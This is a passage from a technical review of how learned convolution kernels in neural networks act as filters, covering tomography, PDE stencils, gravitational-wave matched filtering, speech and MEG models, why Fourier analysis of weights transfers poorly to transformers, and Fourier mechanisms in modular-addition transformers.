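The network's design is restrictive. It applies one multiplier per frequency, the same for every angle, and then back-projects. A penalty also keeps neighbouring multipliers similar. Their values are otherwise free, and the squared error is a convex function of them, so training to convergence produces the same filter from any starting values. Neither the design nor the starting values can explain why the filters depart from the ramp at lower frequencies when there is more noise. This makes the result much better evidence of learning than the earlier recovery of Ram-Lak.

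Which filter counts as correct also depends on the metric used to score the image. On the 30 dB scans, the filter trained on the noisiest data suppressed more of the grain than the matching filter did. It had a higher squared error (4.0 against 2.9) but did better on structural similarity, a measure meant to reflect how people judge images (0.65 against 0.44).

Fathi and colleagues also trained filters for scanning paths that the standard formula does not fit. With an elliptical path, the mean squared error fell from 0.0535 to 0.0032. For another geometry, they trained on simulated circles and reconstructed a real scan of a LEGO brick about as well as a slow iterative method. There is no simple formula to check these filters against.

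### Kernels forced to be derivatives

Simulations of physical laws replace derivatives with weighted sums of neighbouring grid values, and engineers call the weights a stencil. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) points out that a single three-point convolution without bias or nonlinearity is a stencil with learned coefficients. A network trained on data from a differential equation could therefore learn the stencils that numerical analysts use.

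Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *PDE-Net*, wanted to discover an unknown equation and predict its solutions at the same time. Their network advances a field u by one time step with convolutions that stand for u's derivatives and a function that combines them. To know which kernel stands for which derivative, they constrain the kernel's moments:

m_ij = (1/(i! j!)) Σ k₁^i k₂^j q[k₁, k₂],

where q is the kernel and k₁ and k₂ are the horizontal and vertical offsets from its centre. Expanding u in a Taylor series around the centre shows why this works. On a grid with spacing h, the kernel's output is

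m₀₀ u + h(m₁₀ u_x + m₀₁ u_y) + h²(m₂₀ u_xx + m₁₁ u_xy + m₀₂ u_yy) + …

A kernel for h·u_x must therefore have m₀₀ = 0, m₀₁ = 0 and m₁₀ = 1. If m₂₀, m₁₁ and m₀₂ are also zero, the estimate of u_x is accurate to second order, so halving the grid spacing cuts the error to about a quarter. PDE-Net imposes only the first three conditions on this kernel. Its successor, *PDE-Net 2.0* (2018), requires at least second-order accuracy for every derivative.

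For a 3×3 kernel, the second-order version sets six conditions on nine weights, which leaves three free. One family of solutions is

[−a, 0, a; 2a − ½, 0, ½ − 2a; −a, 0, a].

The weights add up to zero, so m₀₀ = 0. The right column adds up to ½ and the left to −½, so m₁₀ = 1. The top and bottom rows are equal, which makes m₀₁ and m₁₁ zero, and the remaining two sums cancel from left to right. Every value of a is allowed. The transfer function is

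i sin θx · [1 − 4a(1 − cos θy)].

| a | Kernel | Bracket at θy = 0 | Bracket at θy = π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | central difference | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | Sobel | 1 | 0 |
| 1/6 | Prewitt | 1 | −1/3 |

All three kernels measure the same slope on smooth fields. On a field that alternates from row to row, the first returns the horizontal slope at full strength, the second returns zero, and the third returns the slope with its sign reversed. Moment conditions fix the transfer function only near zero frequency, so training determines it at fine scales. PDE-Net's weaker conditions allow even more kernels, including the high-pass difference [−1, 1].

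Long and colleagues tested the network on simulated data from a convection–diffusion equation, which describes how something like a pollutant drifts and spreads. The drift coefficients varied from place to place, and the researchers added noise to the data. They initialized each 5×5 or 7×7 kernel as a standard finite difference, then trained the weights that the conditions left free. The network approximately recovered the equation's coefficients and assigned near-zero coefficients to terms that the equation does not contain. It also predicted much better than a version with frozen finite-difference kernels. Predictions stayed usable about ten times longer with 7×7 kernels than with 5×5 ones, but the larger kernels did not improve the estimated coefficients.

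The kernels approximate derivatives because the researchers initialised them as finite differences and imposed moment conditions on them. When the researchers removed both, the network predicted better, but they could no longer tell which equation it had learned. So training on a differential equation does not by itself make each kernel a recognisable derivative.

This is partly because the kernels can be swapped or mixed and the coefficients can compensate, as can happen between the layers of a linear network. For a linear equation, there may be a way around this. At each grid point, one can multiply each kernel by its coefficient, add the results into a single stencil and take its moments. The stencil stays the same when the coefficients compensate for the mixing, so its moments could reveal the equation even when the separate kernels do not.

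### Stencils learned from data

With only one kernel, nothing can trade places. Agyei-Baah, Rahman and Smith (2026), in *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics*, trained a network with three weights on flows that obey the diffusion equation u_t = μu_xx. The simplest textbook scheme for this equation is

u_new[n] = r u[n − 1] + (1 − 2r) u[n] + r u[n + 1], with r = μΔt/Δx²,

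where Δt is the time step and Δx the grid spacing. For r = 1/4, this is the blur [1, 2, 1]/4. The trained weights matched the scheme, and the network then predicted flows of the same kind that it had not seen. The method also worked with exact solutions and with averages from simulations of individual molecules.

The design fixes the kernel's width, but training sets all three weights. Learning them is easy for squared error over a single step, because the problem is ordinary linear regression and the starting weights don't affect the result if the data determine a unique solution. If the training data come from the textbook scheme and are varied enough, that scheme is the only stencil with zero error.

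Some data are not varied enough to determine the filter. For example, the velocity profile of a fluid between a moving wall and a fixed one eventually becomes a straight line. Any symmetric stencil whose weights add up to 1 leaves a straight line unchanged, so data from this steady state cannot determine r. Agyei-Baah and colleagues report that without balanced data or added constraints, the weights can lose their symmetry or fail to preserve a constant field. The training method also matters. By their account, Queiruga showed in 2019 that a one-layer network trained on the heat equation converges to the usual stencil, but that adversarial training, in which a second network judges the output, does not recover it.

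The textbook stencil is also not always the best. According to Agyei-Baah and colleagues, Bar-Sinai and colleagues trained a deep network in 2019 to choose stencil coefficients, and its simulations were accurate on grids four to eight times coarser than finite differences would need.

A Taylor series gives the best stencil for very long waves, but a coarse grid contains many short ones. Take a five-point stencil for the first derivative, [−c₂, −c₁, 0, c₁, c₂], with the transfer function 2i(c₁ sin θ + c₂ sin 2θ). The exact derivative would give iθ. The textbook choice, c₁ = 2/3 and c₂ = −1/12, is 1.2 per cent too low for waves eight points long and 15 per cent too low for waves four points long. The choice c₁ = 0.785 and c₂ = −0.143 is exact for four-point waves and for very long ones, but about 5 per cent too high for eight-point waves. If the data contain a lot of structure about four points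 long, training will produce something like the second stencil, although its formal accuracy is lower.

Bar-Sinai and colleagues' network can do more than a fixed stencil because it computes new coefficients at each point from the surrounding values. Next to a shock, where the solution jumps, a centred stencil mixes values from both sides, while an adaptive one can give more weight to the smoother side. Because its coefficients vary, the network has no single transfer function. Its design keeps the stencils local and applies the same rule everywhere, but the coefficients are learned, so their differences from textbook values provide some information about the data.

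More recent emulators build in locality. *PDE Solvers Should Be Local* (2025) presents a network that replaces the fixed coefficients of finite differences with trainable kernels and advances the solution in explicit time steps. The paper describes the kernels as learned derivatives, but confirming this requires checking their moments, not just the network's accuracy, since the unconstrained version of PDE-Net also predicted well.

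### Matched filters for gravitational waves

The signal from two merging black holes is far weaker than the noise in most of a detector's frequency range, but relativity predicts its shape. Matched filtering slides the predicted shape, or template, along the data and looks for a high score. If the template has the transform ĥ(k) and the noise has power S(k), the filter with the greatest ratio of signal to noise is

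ŵ(k) = ĥ(k)/S(k).

Dividing by S(k) gives less weight to frequencies at which the detector is noisy. A convolution layer computes the same sliding sum with its kernel, so a search with many templates is a layer with one long kernel per template. The search then takes the highest score, which ReLU can compute because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

Yan and colleagues prove this equivalence in *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (2021). They also built two networks, MNet-Shallow and MNet-Deep, that perform matched filtering exactly before training and can improve on it with training. On real data from the LIGO detectors with artificial signals added, the trained networks did significantly better than matched filtering at false positive rates above 0.005 per cent. At one test per second, that rate would produce about four false alarms a day.

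It may seem odd that anything can beat an optimal filter. But ŵ is optimal only for one known signal in Gaussian noise. In practice, the masses of the black holes are unknown, and the usual search takes the best score from many templates. When the probability π_j of each template is known, the optimal test adds up the evidence from all of them,

Σ_j π_j exp(z_j − E_j/2),

where z_j is the score of template j and E_j its strength relative to the noise. Training can bring the later layers closer to this sum without changing a single filter. Real detector noise also contains bursts that are not Gaussian, which leaves further room for improvement.

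The researchers set these filters before training, so a trained filter that still resembles a black-hole signal doesn't show that training can find such a filter. Only the changes made during training are informative, as with the re-trained turbulence filters. Restoring the original filters after training, while keeping the trained later layers, would show how much of the improvement depends on changes to the filters.

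### Filters for sound

Speech engineers have long split sound into bands spaced roughly as in human hearing, narrow at low frequencies and wider at high ones. A network that takes the raw sound wave as input could learn different bands. SincNet, which Ravanelli and Bengio introduced in 2018 for recognising speakers, restricts this choice. Apart from a smooth window that tapers its ends, each kernel in its first layer is

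g[n] = (sin θ₂n − sin θ₁n)/(πn),

which is the difference between two ideal low-pass filters. It passes frequencies between θ₁ and θ₂, and training can move only these two limits. The band-pass shape is therefore imposed, and since the limits start at hearing-based values, so is much of any resemblance to the ear. What training contributes is the movement of the limits. Ordinary kernels with random starting weights would be a better test of whether speech data alone lead to hearing-like filters.

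### What a kernel passes and what it depends on

Networks trained on brain recordings can learn their filters freely, though theory does not specify the correct ones. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. In *Group‐level brain decoding with deep learning*, Csaky, van Es and colleagues (2023) used MEG recordings from 15 people who each saw 118 pictures 30 times. They trained a version of WaveNet, a convolutional network first used for audio, from random weights to tell from one second of data which picture a person was looking at. It was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for guessing.

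Each kernel has only two weights, a and b, but their spacing doubles from layer to layer, from 1 time step to 32. For spacing d, the squared magnitude of the transfer function is

a² + b² + 2ab cos(dθ).

In the last layer, a kernel's frequency response rises and falls about every 8 Hz, and no single kernel can isolate one band. Together, the six layers span 64 time steps, about a quarter of a second, which is enough to separate frequencies roughly 4 Hz apart.

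Csaky and colleagues therefore measured the kernels inside the working network in two ways. First, they fed the network white noise, which is random noise with equal power at all frequencies, and recorded the spectrum of a kernel's output. Second, they took the Fourier transform of a trial from real recordings, shuffled the coefficients within a narrow frequency band, transformed the result back, and measured how much the kernel's output changed.

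In his thesis, *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, Csaky (2023) reports that the response to white noise is broad in the early layers and more selective in deeper ones, generally favouring frequencies below 20 Hz. With shuffled recordings, the effect falls steadily with frequency in every layer and kernel, except for a clear peak at 10 Hz.

These two measurements can disagree even for a linear filter. White noise contains every frequency equally, so the output spectrum depends only on the filter. Shuffling a band changes the output in proportion to the filter's response times the amount of that frequency in the data. Suppose a kernel passes 10 Hz unchanged and doubles 40 Hz, and the recordings are ten times stronger at 10 Hz than at 40 Hz. The white-noise output is then twice as strong at 40 Hz as at 10 Hz, but shuffling changes the output five times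 as much at 10 Hz as at 40 Hz. The nonlinear steps between layers can add to the disagreement because they respond differently to noise and to real recordings.

A kernel that passes all frequencies equally would therefore have a shuffling curve shaped like the spectrum of the recordings, which for MEG falls with frequency and has a peak at 10 Hz. Csaky and colleagues note that their kernels' curves match this spectrum and take the match as a sign that the kernels encode meaningful information. But an untrained network would probably give much the same curve. Dividing the curve by the amplitude of the recordings at each frequency would remove most of this effect.

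A frequency can also change a kernel's output without helping the network to recognise pictures. Testing whether it helps requires shuffling that frequency band and measuring the loss in accuracy. An earlier analysis of this kind, on the same recordings but with a linear model, found no clear peak at 10 Hz. Csaky and colleagues suggest in the article that looking at the weights can reveal more or different information, while the thesis attributes the difference to the earlier analysis's lower sampling rate. Another possibility is that the 10 Hz rhythm is strong in the recordings but carries little information about the picture.

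The white-noise result is better evidence that training shaped the filters. At 250 samples per second, frequencies run up to 125 Hz. Multiplying white noise by 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on swaps low and high frequencies, and has the same effect on this network as reversing the sign of b in the layer with spacing 1. Both signs are equally likely before training, so an untrained network is as likely to favour frequencies above 62.5 Hz as below, apart from the effect of constant inputs and biases. If the five kernels that Csaky plots per layer are typical of more than 100,000, the general preference for frequencies below 20 Hz must come from training. It may not come from the pictures, since the recordings are strongest at low frequencies whatever the person sees. Training the same network with shuffled picture labels would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the recordings' strong low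 frequencies.

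## Why weight filters do not carry over directly to language models

A Fourier transform can be applied to any list of numbers, including the weights of a language model, but the result describes a filter only under certain conditions. For a turbulence network, the argument from a kernel's transform to the scales it selects has four premises:

1. The layer is shift-equivariant along some axis, so that one kernel describes its effect everywhere on that axis.
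2. Distance along the axis means something in the task. In a fluid, it determines how large an eddy is.
3. The data have a known spectrum along the axis, which gives researchers an idea of what a useful filter should pass.
4. The layer is close to linear over the inputs that matter, so that its factor for one wavenumber hardly depends on what else the input contains.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a learned list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to them. Researchers call the running totals the residual stream. Within a block, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Leaving out normalisation, a block with one attention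 head computes

z_i = x_i + Σ_j A_ij V x_j,  x_i′ = z_i + MLP(z_i),

where x_i is the list for token i and V is a learned matrix. To find the attention weights A_ij, the head scores how well each token j matches token i. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 for each i. In models that generate text, a causal mask sets A_ij to zero for every token j that comes after i.

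The residual stream is a table with a row for each token and a column for each embedding coordinate. One could take a Fourier transform along either axis.

### Embedding coordinates have no order

If a token has the embedding (1, 0, −1, 0), and the next layer multiplies it by the weights (a, b, c, d) and adds up the results, the output is a − c. If we swap the second and third coordinates of both lists, the embedding becomes (1, −1, 0, 0), the weights become (a, c, b, d), and the output is still a − c.

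Reordering the weights changes the spectrum. The transform of (1, 0, −1, 0) has all its power at θ = π/2, while that of (1, −1, 0, 0) peaks at the Nyquist limit. Under the largest-peak rule, the first list is band-pass and the second is high-pass, although the network computes the same function in both cases.

The same swap works in a full transformer if one applies the same reordering to every matrix that takes input from the residual stream or adds to it. Random starting weights are equally likely in any order, so training does not favor orders that put related coordinates side by side. Averaged over all orders, a list of numbers has equal power at every wavenumber above zero. Any peak in the spectrum of an embedding therefore comes from the numbering of its coordinates.

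Reordering the channels of a convolutional network does not change the spectrum of its kernels. Each 5×5 kernel moves to a new place in the layer's list, but its 25 weights stay in the same arrangement because they correspond to neighbouring points on the grid. Researchers have found Fourier structure in transformers, for example in rotary position encoding and in representations of numbers, but it involves frequency over text positions or number values rather than over the order of the coordinates.

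### Attention weights change with the text

Token position is a better candidate for Fourier analysis, since tokens have an order. Attention would be a convolution along the text, with an ordinary transfer function, if the attention weight A_ij depended only on the distance i − j, but it also depends on what the tokens are.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google language model, that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to a special marker at the start of the text, which contributes very little to the output. After an apostrophe, the head acts like the kernel [0, 1], which copies the previous value and passes every wavenumber at full strength. Elsewhere, it acts almost like a kernel of zeros. The weights are the same in both cases, so they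 do not define a single transfer function.

The main obstacle is that language models are not linear. Shift-equivariance roughly holds in models whose attention scores depend on relative position, because moving a passage along the text moves the output with it, apart from effects of the first token and the mask. For one particular text, researchers can hold the attention matrix A fixed and treat attention as linear. But A generally has different weights in each row, so it mixes wavenumbers much as ReLU does, and it changes with the text.

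Distance between tokens is also a less reliable measure of how strongly they interact than distance between points in a fluid. The verb comes one word after its subject in "The keys are lost" and five words after it in "The keys to the old cabinet are lost", but the grammatical relation is the same. Nearby words still tend to be more closely related than distant ones, so token position is not arbitrary in the way the order of embedding coordinates is.

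### Does attention smooth the text?

Even without a fixed transfer function, attention might always favour slow variation, because each output is a weighted average. In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved that applying a softmax attention matrix repeatedly leaves only a constant signal. Every entry of the matrix is positive and every row adds up to 1, so attention leaves a constant signal unchanged, and all the matrix's other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude.

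Wang and colleagues call any operation with this property a low-pass filter, which is a weaker condition than the usual one. For example, four tokens on a ring might each give a weight of 0.45 to themselves, 0.45 to the token opposite and 0.05 to each neighbour. The resulting matrix multiplies a constant by 1, a wave of period four by 0, and a wave of period two by 0.8. This would usually be called a band-stop filter, but it still satisfies the definition because applying it repeatedly shrinks the wave of period two towards zero.

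The theorem also says little about a single layer. For n tokens with scores between −α and α, Wang and colleagues show that attention multiplies the size of the non-constant part by at most

‖V‖ · √(n e^{2α} / (e^{2α} + n − 1)),

where ‖V‖ is the largest factor by which V can stretch a vector. The square root is never below 1, so the bound guarantees smoothing only if V shrinks its input. It is also loose. With α = 0, attention is a plain average that removes the whole non-constant part, but the bound would allow all of it through when ‖V‖ = 1.

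The proof assumes that every token can attend to every other, as in the image classifiers that Wang and colleagues studied. With a causal mask, repeated attention still converges to a constant across tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value never changes, and every later token gradually approaches that value.

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured activation spectra in trained image transformers. Attention layers almost always reduced the amplitude at the highest frequency, except in the early part of the network, where they increased it. MLPs increased this amplitude, even though an MLP acts on each image patch separately and so has no spatial kernel. An activation spectrum can therefore change substantially without any spatial filter in the weights. Park and Kim summarise their results by calling attention low-pass and convolutions high-pass,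 but their description of convolutions is too general, since turbulence networks contain many low-pass kernels.

The residual connection can reverse the effect of attention. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analysed a simplified transformer that repeats the same attention matrix and weights in every layer and has no MLP. If λ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix and μ an eigenvalue of the combined value and output weights, the layer multiplies the corresponding pattern by

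1 + μλ.

The constant pattern has λ = 1. Suppose another has λ = 0.2. If μ = 0.5, the layer multiplies the two by 1.5 and 1.1, so its output is smoother across the text. If μ = −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so the non-constant pattern becomes relatively stronger. In this second case the layer subtracts a blurred copy from the original, as the high-pass kernel [−1, 2, −1]/4 does.

Dovonon and colleagues found that four image classifiers trained on ImageNet became smoother with depth, while a small one trained on CIFAR became less smooth. A trained version of the language model BERT alternated between becoming smoother and becoming less smooth.

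### Evidence from larger language models

More recent studies of language models have mostly measured the cosine similarity of token vectors rather than their spectra. The two are related at zero frequency. If n token vectors have equal length and an average cosine similarity of ρ, the constant part holds a share

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of their total energy. For a long text, this is close to ρ. Cosine similarity therefore shows how much of the signal is constant, but not how the rest divides between slow and fast variation.

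Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, measured how attention changes the similarity between token vectors in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B. The value and output weights made the vectors less similar, and the attention weights made them more similar again. On average, the vectors ended up slightly more similar than before the attention step. The increase was larger in heads that spread their attention widely, and larger still when the attention weights were replaced with uniform ones. Each head's output had been rescaled to match the size of the residual stream, so the figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its strength in the working model.

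Many heads avoid smoothing by attending almost entirely to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in about 80 per cent of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. In Gemma 7B, they changed one input word, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. When they removed the special marker at the start of the text, the change affected the other tokens' vectors much more, and attention became more evenly spread.

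In other heads, each token attends mainly to itself, which passes all wavenumbers equally. Súkeník and colleagues found that 9.5 per cent of heads in Gemma 7B place at least 40 per cent of their attention on the current token, compared with 0.6 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B.

These results only partly support the smoothing theory. Attention tends to strengthen the constant part of the signal in trained language models, but the average effect of a step is small, and many heads hardly mix tokens. The models tested date from 2019 to 2024. None of these measurements shows that attention passes patterns with a period of 100 tokens more strongly than patterns with a period of 10.

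### Filtering the activations instead

Researchers can study structure at different scales in a language model by applying their own filter to its activations, without finding one in its weights. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) did this with BERT, which represents each token by 768 numbers. They followed one coordinate at a time along a text of up to 512 tokens and wrote its values as a sum of cosines. They then kept one band of frequencies, set the others to zero and transformed the result back. They trained a simple classifier to perform a language task from the filtered vectors.

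| Band | Cosine index | Period in tokens, as published | Period in tokens, recalculated | Task with highest accuracy in this band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 256 or more | 1,024 or constant | topic of the document |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 | none |
| Mid | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 | type of utterance in a dialogue |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 | none |
| High | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 | part of speech |

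The periods that Tamkin and colleagues publish for their frequency bands appear to be four times too short. In their transform, the cosine with index k completes k/2 oscillations over 512 tokens, so its period is 1,024/k tokens. A wave sampled once per token cannot have a period below two tokens. The correction does not change the order of the bands, but the band they associate with single words covers variation over two to eight tokens.

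The low band gave much better accuracy on document topics than the unfiltered vectors did, but the gain may come from averaging rather than from how BERT arranges topic information. The cosine with index 0 captures the average over the whole text, so the low-pass filter gives the classifier information from every token, while without the filter it has to predict the topic from one token's vector. Averaging would help even if the topic information were scattered irregularly through the text. Shuffling the vectors before filtering would test this explanation, because it changes their order but not their average. If topic accuracy stayed high and utterance accuracy fell, only the utterance result would depend on slow variation along the text.

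Tamkin and colleagues also built the filters into the model. They divided the 768 coordinates into five groups, restricted each group to one frequency band and continued training for 50,000 steps. They then compared this model with an ordinary BERT given the same extra training. The filtered model was more accurate on topics (51 per cent against 32) and utterance types (54 against 47), but slightly less accurate on parts of speech (94.4 against 95.9). When the researchers hid 100 consecutive tokens, the filtered model gave the correct ones a higher probability, so it was making better use of distant context.

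This method avoids the problem of changing attention weights, because the researchers choose the filter and know its response exactly. It shows which information varies at which rate, but not how the network produced that information. The built-in version suits BERT better than a model that generates text, because BERT processes the whole text at once. In a generating model, a cosine filter over the whole text would give the model access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

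### Language models with real convolutions

Some language models contain convolution kernels, and the objection about changing weights does not apply to these kernels. Mamba is a family of models that replace attention with a recurrence, a running state that each new token updates. *LongMamba* (2025) gives the equations of the Mamba block, which applies a causal convolution along the text before the recurrence. By default, each channel has its own kernel of four weights, covering the current token and the three before it. This kernel has an exact transfer function, and since it does not mix channels, it is as easy to isolate as the kernels of a depthwise-separable image network.

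These short convolutions help the models with associative recall, a task in which a model is given pairs of keys and values and must later return the value paired with a repeated key. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), Mamba failed to learn the task without its short convolution. Based, a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, did significantly worse with long kernels in place of its short ones.

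Associative recall requires the model to connect a value with the key just before it, and a kernel can help by carrying information forward one token. The simplest such kernel is [0, 1], with the current token first, and the delay appears only in the phase of its frequency response. The kernels [1, 1] and [1, −1] also bring in the previous token, but the first is low-pass and the second is high-pass. If two channels hold the same values and use these two kernels, half the sum of their outputs is the current value and half the difference is the previous one. A label such as "low-pass" could therefore be correct without describing what the kernel contributes to recall.

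Labeling kernels as low-pass or high-pass would again require a baseline from untrained weights. Even among random two-point kernels, half are low-pass because their weights have the same sign, and half are high-pass because the signs differ.

The recurrence that follows the convolution is itself a filter if its coefficients stay fixed. In the simplest case, h[n] = a h[n − 1] + b x[n] and the output is c h[n], which amounts to convolution with the endless kernel cb, cab, ca²b and so on. The magnitude of its transfer function is

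|W(θ)| = |cb| / √(1 + a² − 2a cos θ).

For a = 0.9, a constant signal comes through 19 times as strongly as one that flips sign at every step. S4, a design that preceded Mamba, keeps its coefficients fixed but replaces a with a matrix, which allows more varied filters. Mamba computes its coefficients from the input, so each text has its own filter, as with attention.

Shin, Kim and Park (2026), in *Graph Signal Processing Meets Mamba2*, calculated the frequency responses of Mamba2's recurrence for given inputs. Most were smooth and favoured low frequencies, and many heads had nearly the same response. Some of this may come from the design, because Mamba2 uses a single number between 0 and 1 in place of a, and any such number gives a low-pass filter when b and c are fixed. Only changes in b and c along the text can produce another shape, so an untrained Mamba2 would be a useful comparison.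 Shin and colleagues did not analyse the short convolutions.

They also designed a variant that selects heads for each token according to how much the token differs from the average of the text so far. With 218 million parameters, it averaged 42.9 per cent on eight reasoning tasks, against 41.6 per cent for a Mamba2 with 370 million. Its filters were more varied and passed more high frequencies. However, the difference from a running average contains every frequency except the constant component, so the improvement may come from giving the model more information about each token. The score fell to 41.1 per cent when they kept the selection of heads but stopped using this difference to adjust the recurrence.

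Hyena, a design Poli and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes closest to the networks used in physics. Its kernels can be as long as the text, so they can separate neighbouring wavenumbers as a Fourier neural operator does. A small network generates each kernel's weights from their positions, and a decaying window reduces the weights for distant tokens. Every kernel has a well-defined spectrum, though the window partly determines its shape. Hyena also multiplies the filtered signal at each position by numbers computed from the input. This mixes wavenumbers, so the kernel's transfer function describes only one step of the layer.

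### No reference spectrum for text

Weight-filter analysis does not carry over directly to these convolutional models because it requires a known input spectrum. Unlike velocity in a fluid, which has a value that does not depend on any network, tokens are not quantities. A text therefore has no spectrum until a model assigns numbers to its tokens, and another model will assign different numbers.

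*FreqKV* (2025), a method for compressing what a language model stores about earlier text, is based on the idea that text signals have most of their energy at low frequencies. Part of that energy may come from a constant that the token vectors share, which shuffling them would not change. A fair test would therefore subtract the average and compare what remains with a shuffled version of it. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) provides suitable measures for sequences of numbers given to language models, including the share of a layer's energy above a chosen frequency along the token positions and the effective number of contributing frequencies.

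Such measurements could show what is typical of a given model, but not which filters it needs. In turbulence, the equations of motion determine how energy moves between scales, and the difference between two flows' subgrid terms shows which scales a re-trained closure has to correct. No comparable theory predicts from grammar or meaning how much a token vector should vary over 10 tokens or over 100. If a Mamba kernel turned out to be band-pass with a peak at eight tokens, researchers would have to test experimentally whether that period mattered.

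## Fourier structure that has been found in transformers

Text has no spectrum of its own, but some of what a transformer processes has a natural order, such as integers or the positions of characters in a line. Distance along such an axis is meaningful in the task, which is one of the four premises for reading a kernel as a filter. When researchers take Fourier transforms along these axes, rather than along the embedding coordinates, they often find a few strong frequencies. In some cases they have also tested whether the network needs those frequencies.

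### Modular addition

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 = 1 because 8 is one more than 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-block transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 possible sums for training and the rest for testing. The model has 128 embedding coordinates, four attention heads and an MLP with 512 neurons, and it outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers.

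The network memorised its training examples first. It answered the other sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking.

Each number enters the network as a separate symbol, so any numerical order in the embedding must come from training. To look for it, Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each embedding coordinate's values over the numbers 0 to 112, then combined the results for all 128 coordinates. Renumbering the coordinates does not change this total.

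The trained embedding had significant power at only six of the 56 frequencies, whereas a random embedding would have roughly equal power at all of them. Later parts of the network mainly used five of the six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 oscillations over the 113 numbers.

For each of these key frequencies k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Attention and the MLP combine them according to the angle-addition identities:

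cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

sin(w(a + b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

For every candidate answer c, the output weights multiply the first result by cos wc and the second by sin wc, and add:

cos(w(a + b)) cos wc + sin(w(a + b)) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, that happens only for the correct c.

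Modulo 7, one step on the circle is 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1. The table gives cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7) for each frequency.

| Steps between c and the correct answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
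| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any single frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, but its lead over the next-best answer is small. The lead is 0.38 for k = 1 and 3.5 with all three frequencies. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015, which slight errors in the weights could eliminate. The network's five frequencies, weighted equally, give the correct answer a score of 5 and the best wrong answer a score of 2.59.

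The distinction between "high" and "low" frequencies has no meaning in modular addition. If every number modulo 7 is doubled, all the sums remain true, but a wave that made one oscillation over the old order makes three over the new one. Multiplication can relabel the numbers in the same way for any prime modulus, so frequency 14 is no coarser than frequency 52. The spectrum therefore shows only which waves the network uses.

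### What the ablations found

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in both weights and activations. The weights from the MLP to the logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. When the researchers projected the MLP's activations onto these directions, sin(w(a + b)) and cos(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

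They then altered the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answers higher probability. Giving equal probability to each of 113 answers results in a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the sin(w(a + b)) and cos(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
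| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Deleting any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not raise it. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the key frequencies than a sparse spectrum alone.

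Nanda and colleagues also used the key frequencies to explain the delay in learning. At different points in training, they measured how well the network did with only these frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. The Fourier mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy improved afterwards, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

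The result does not depend on attention. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of Fourier algorithm in a recurrent network and confirms, by changing the weights, that the algorithm is important for accuracy.

### The clock and the pizza

A network can depend on these frequencies without multiplying sines and cosines as the identities above require. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had attention weights fixed at a constant, so attention could only add the two embeddings. Both models arranged the numbers on circles.

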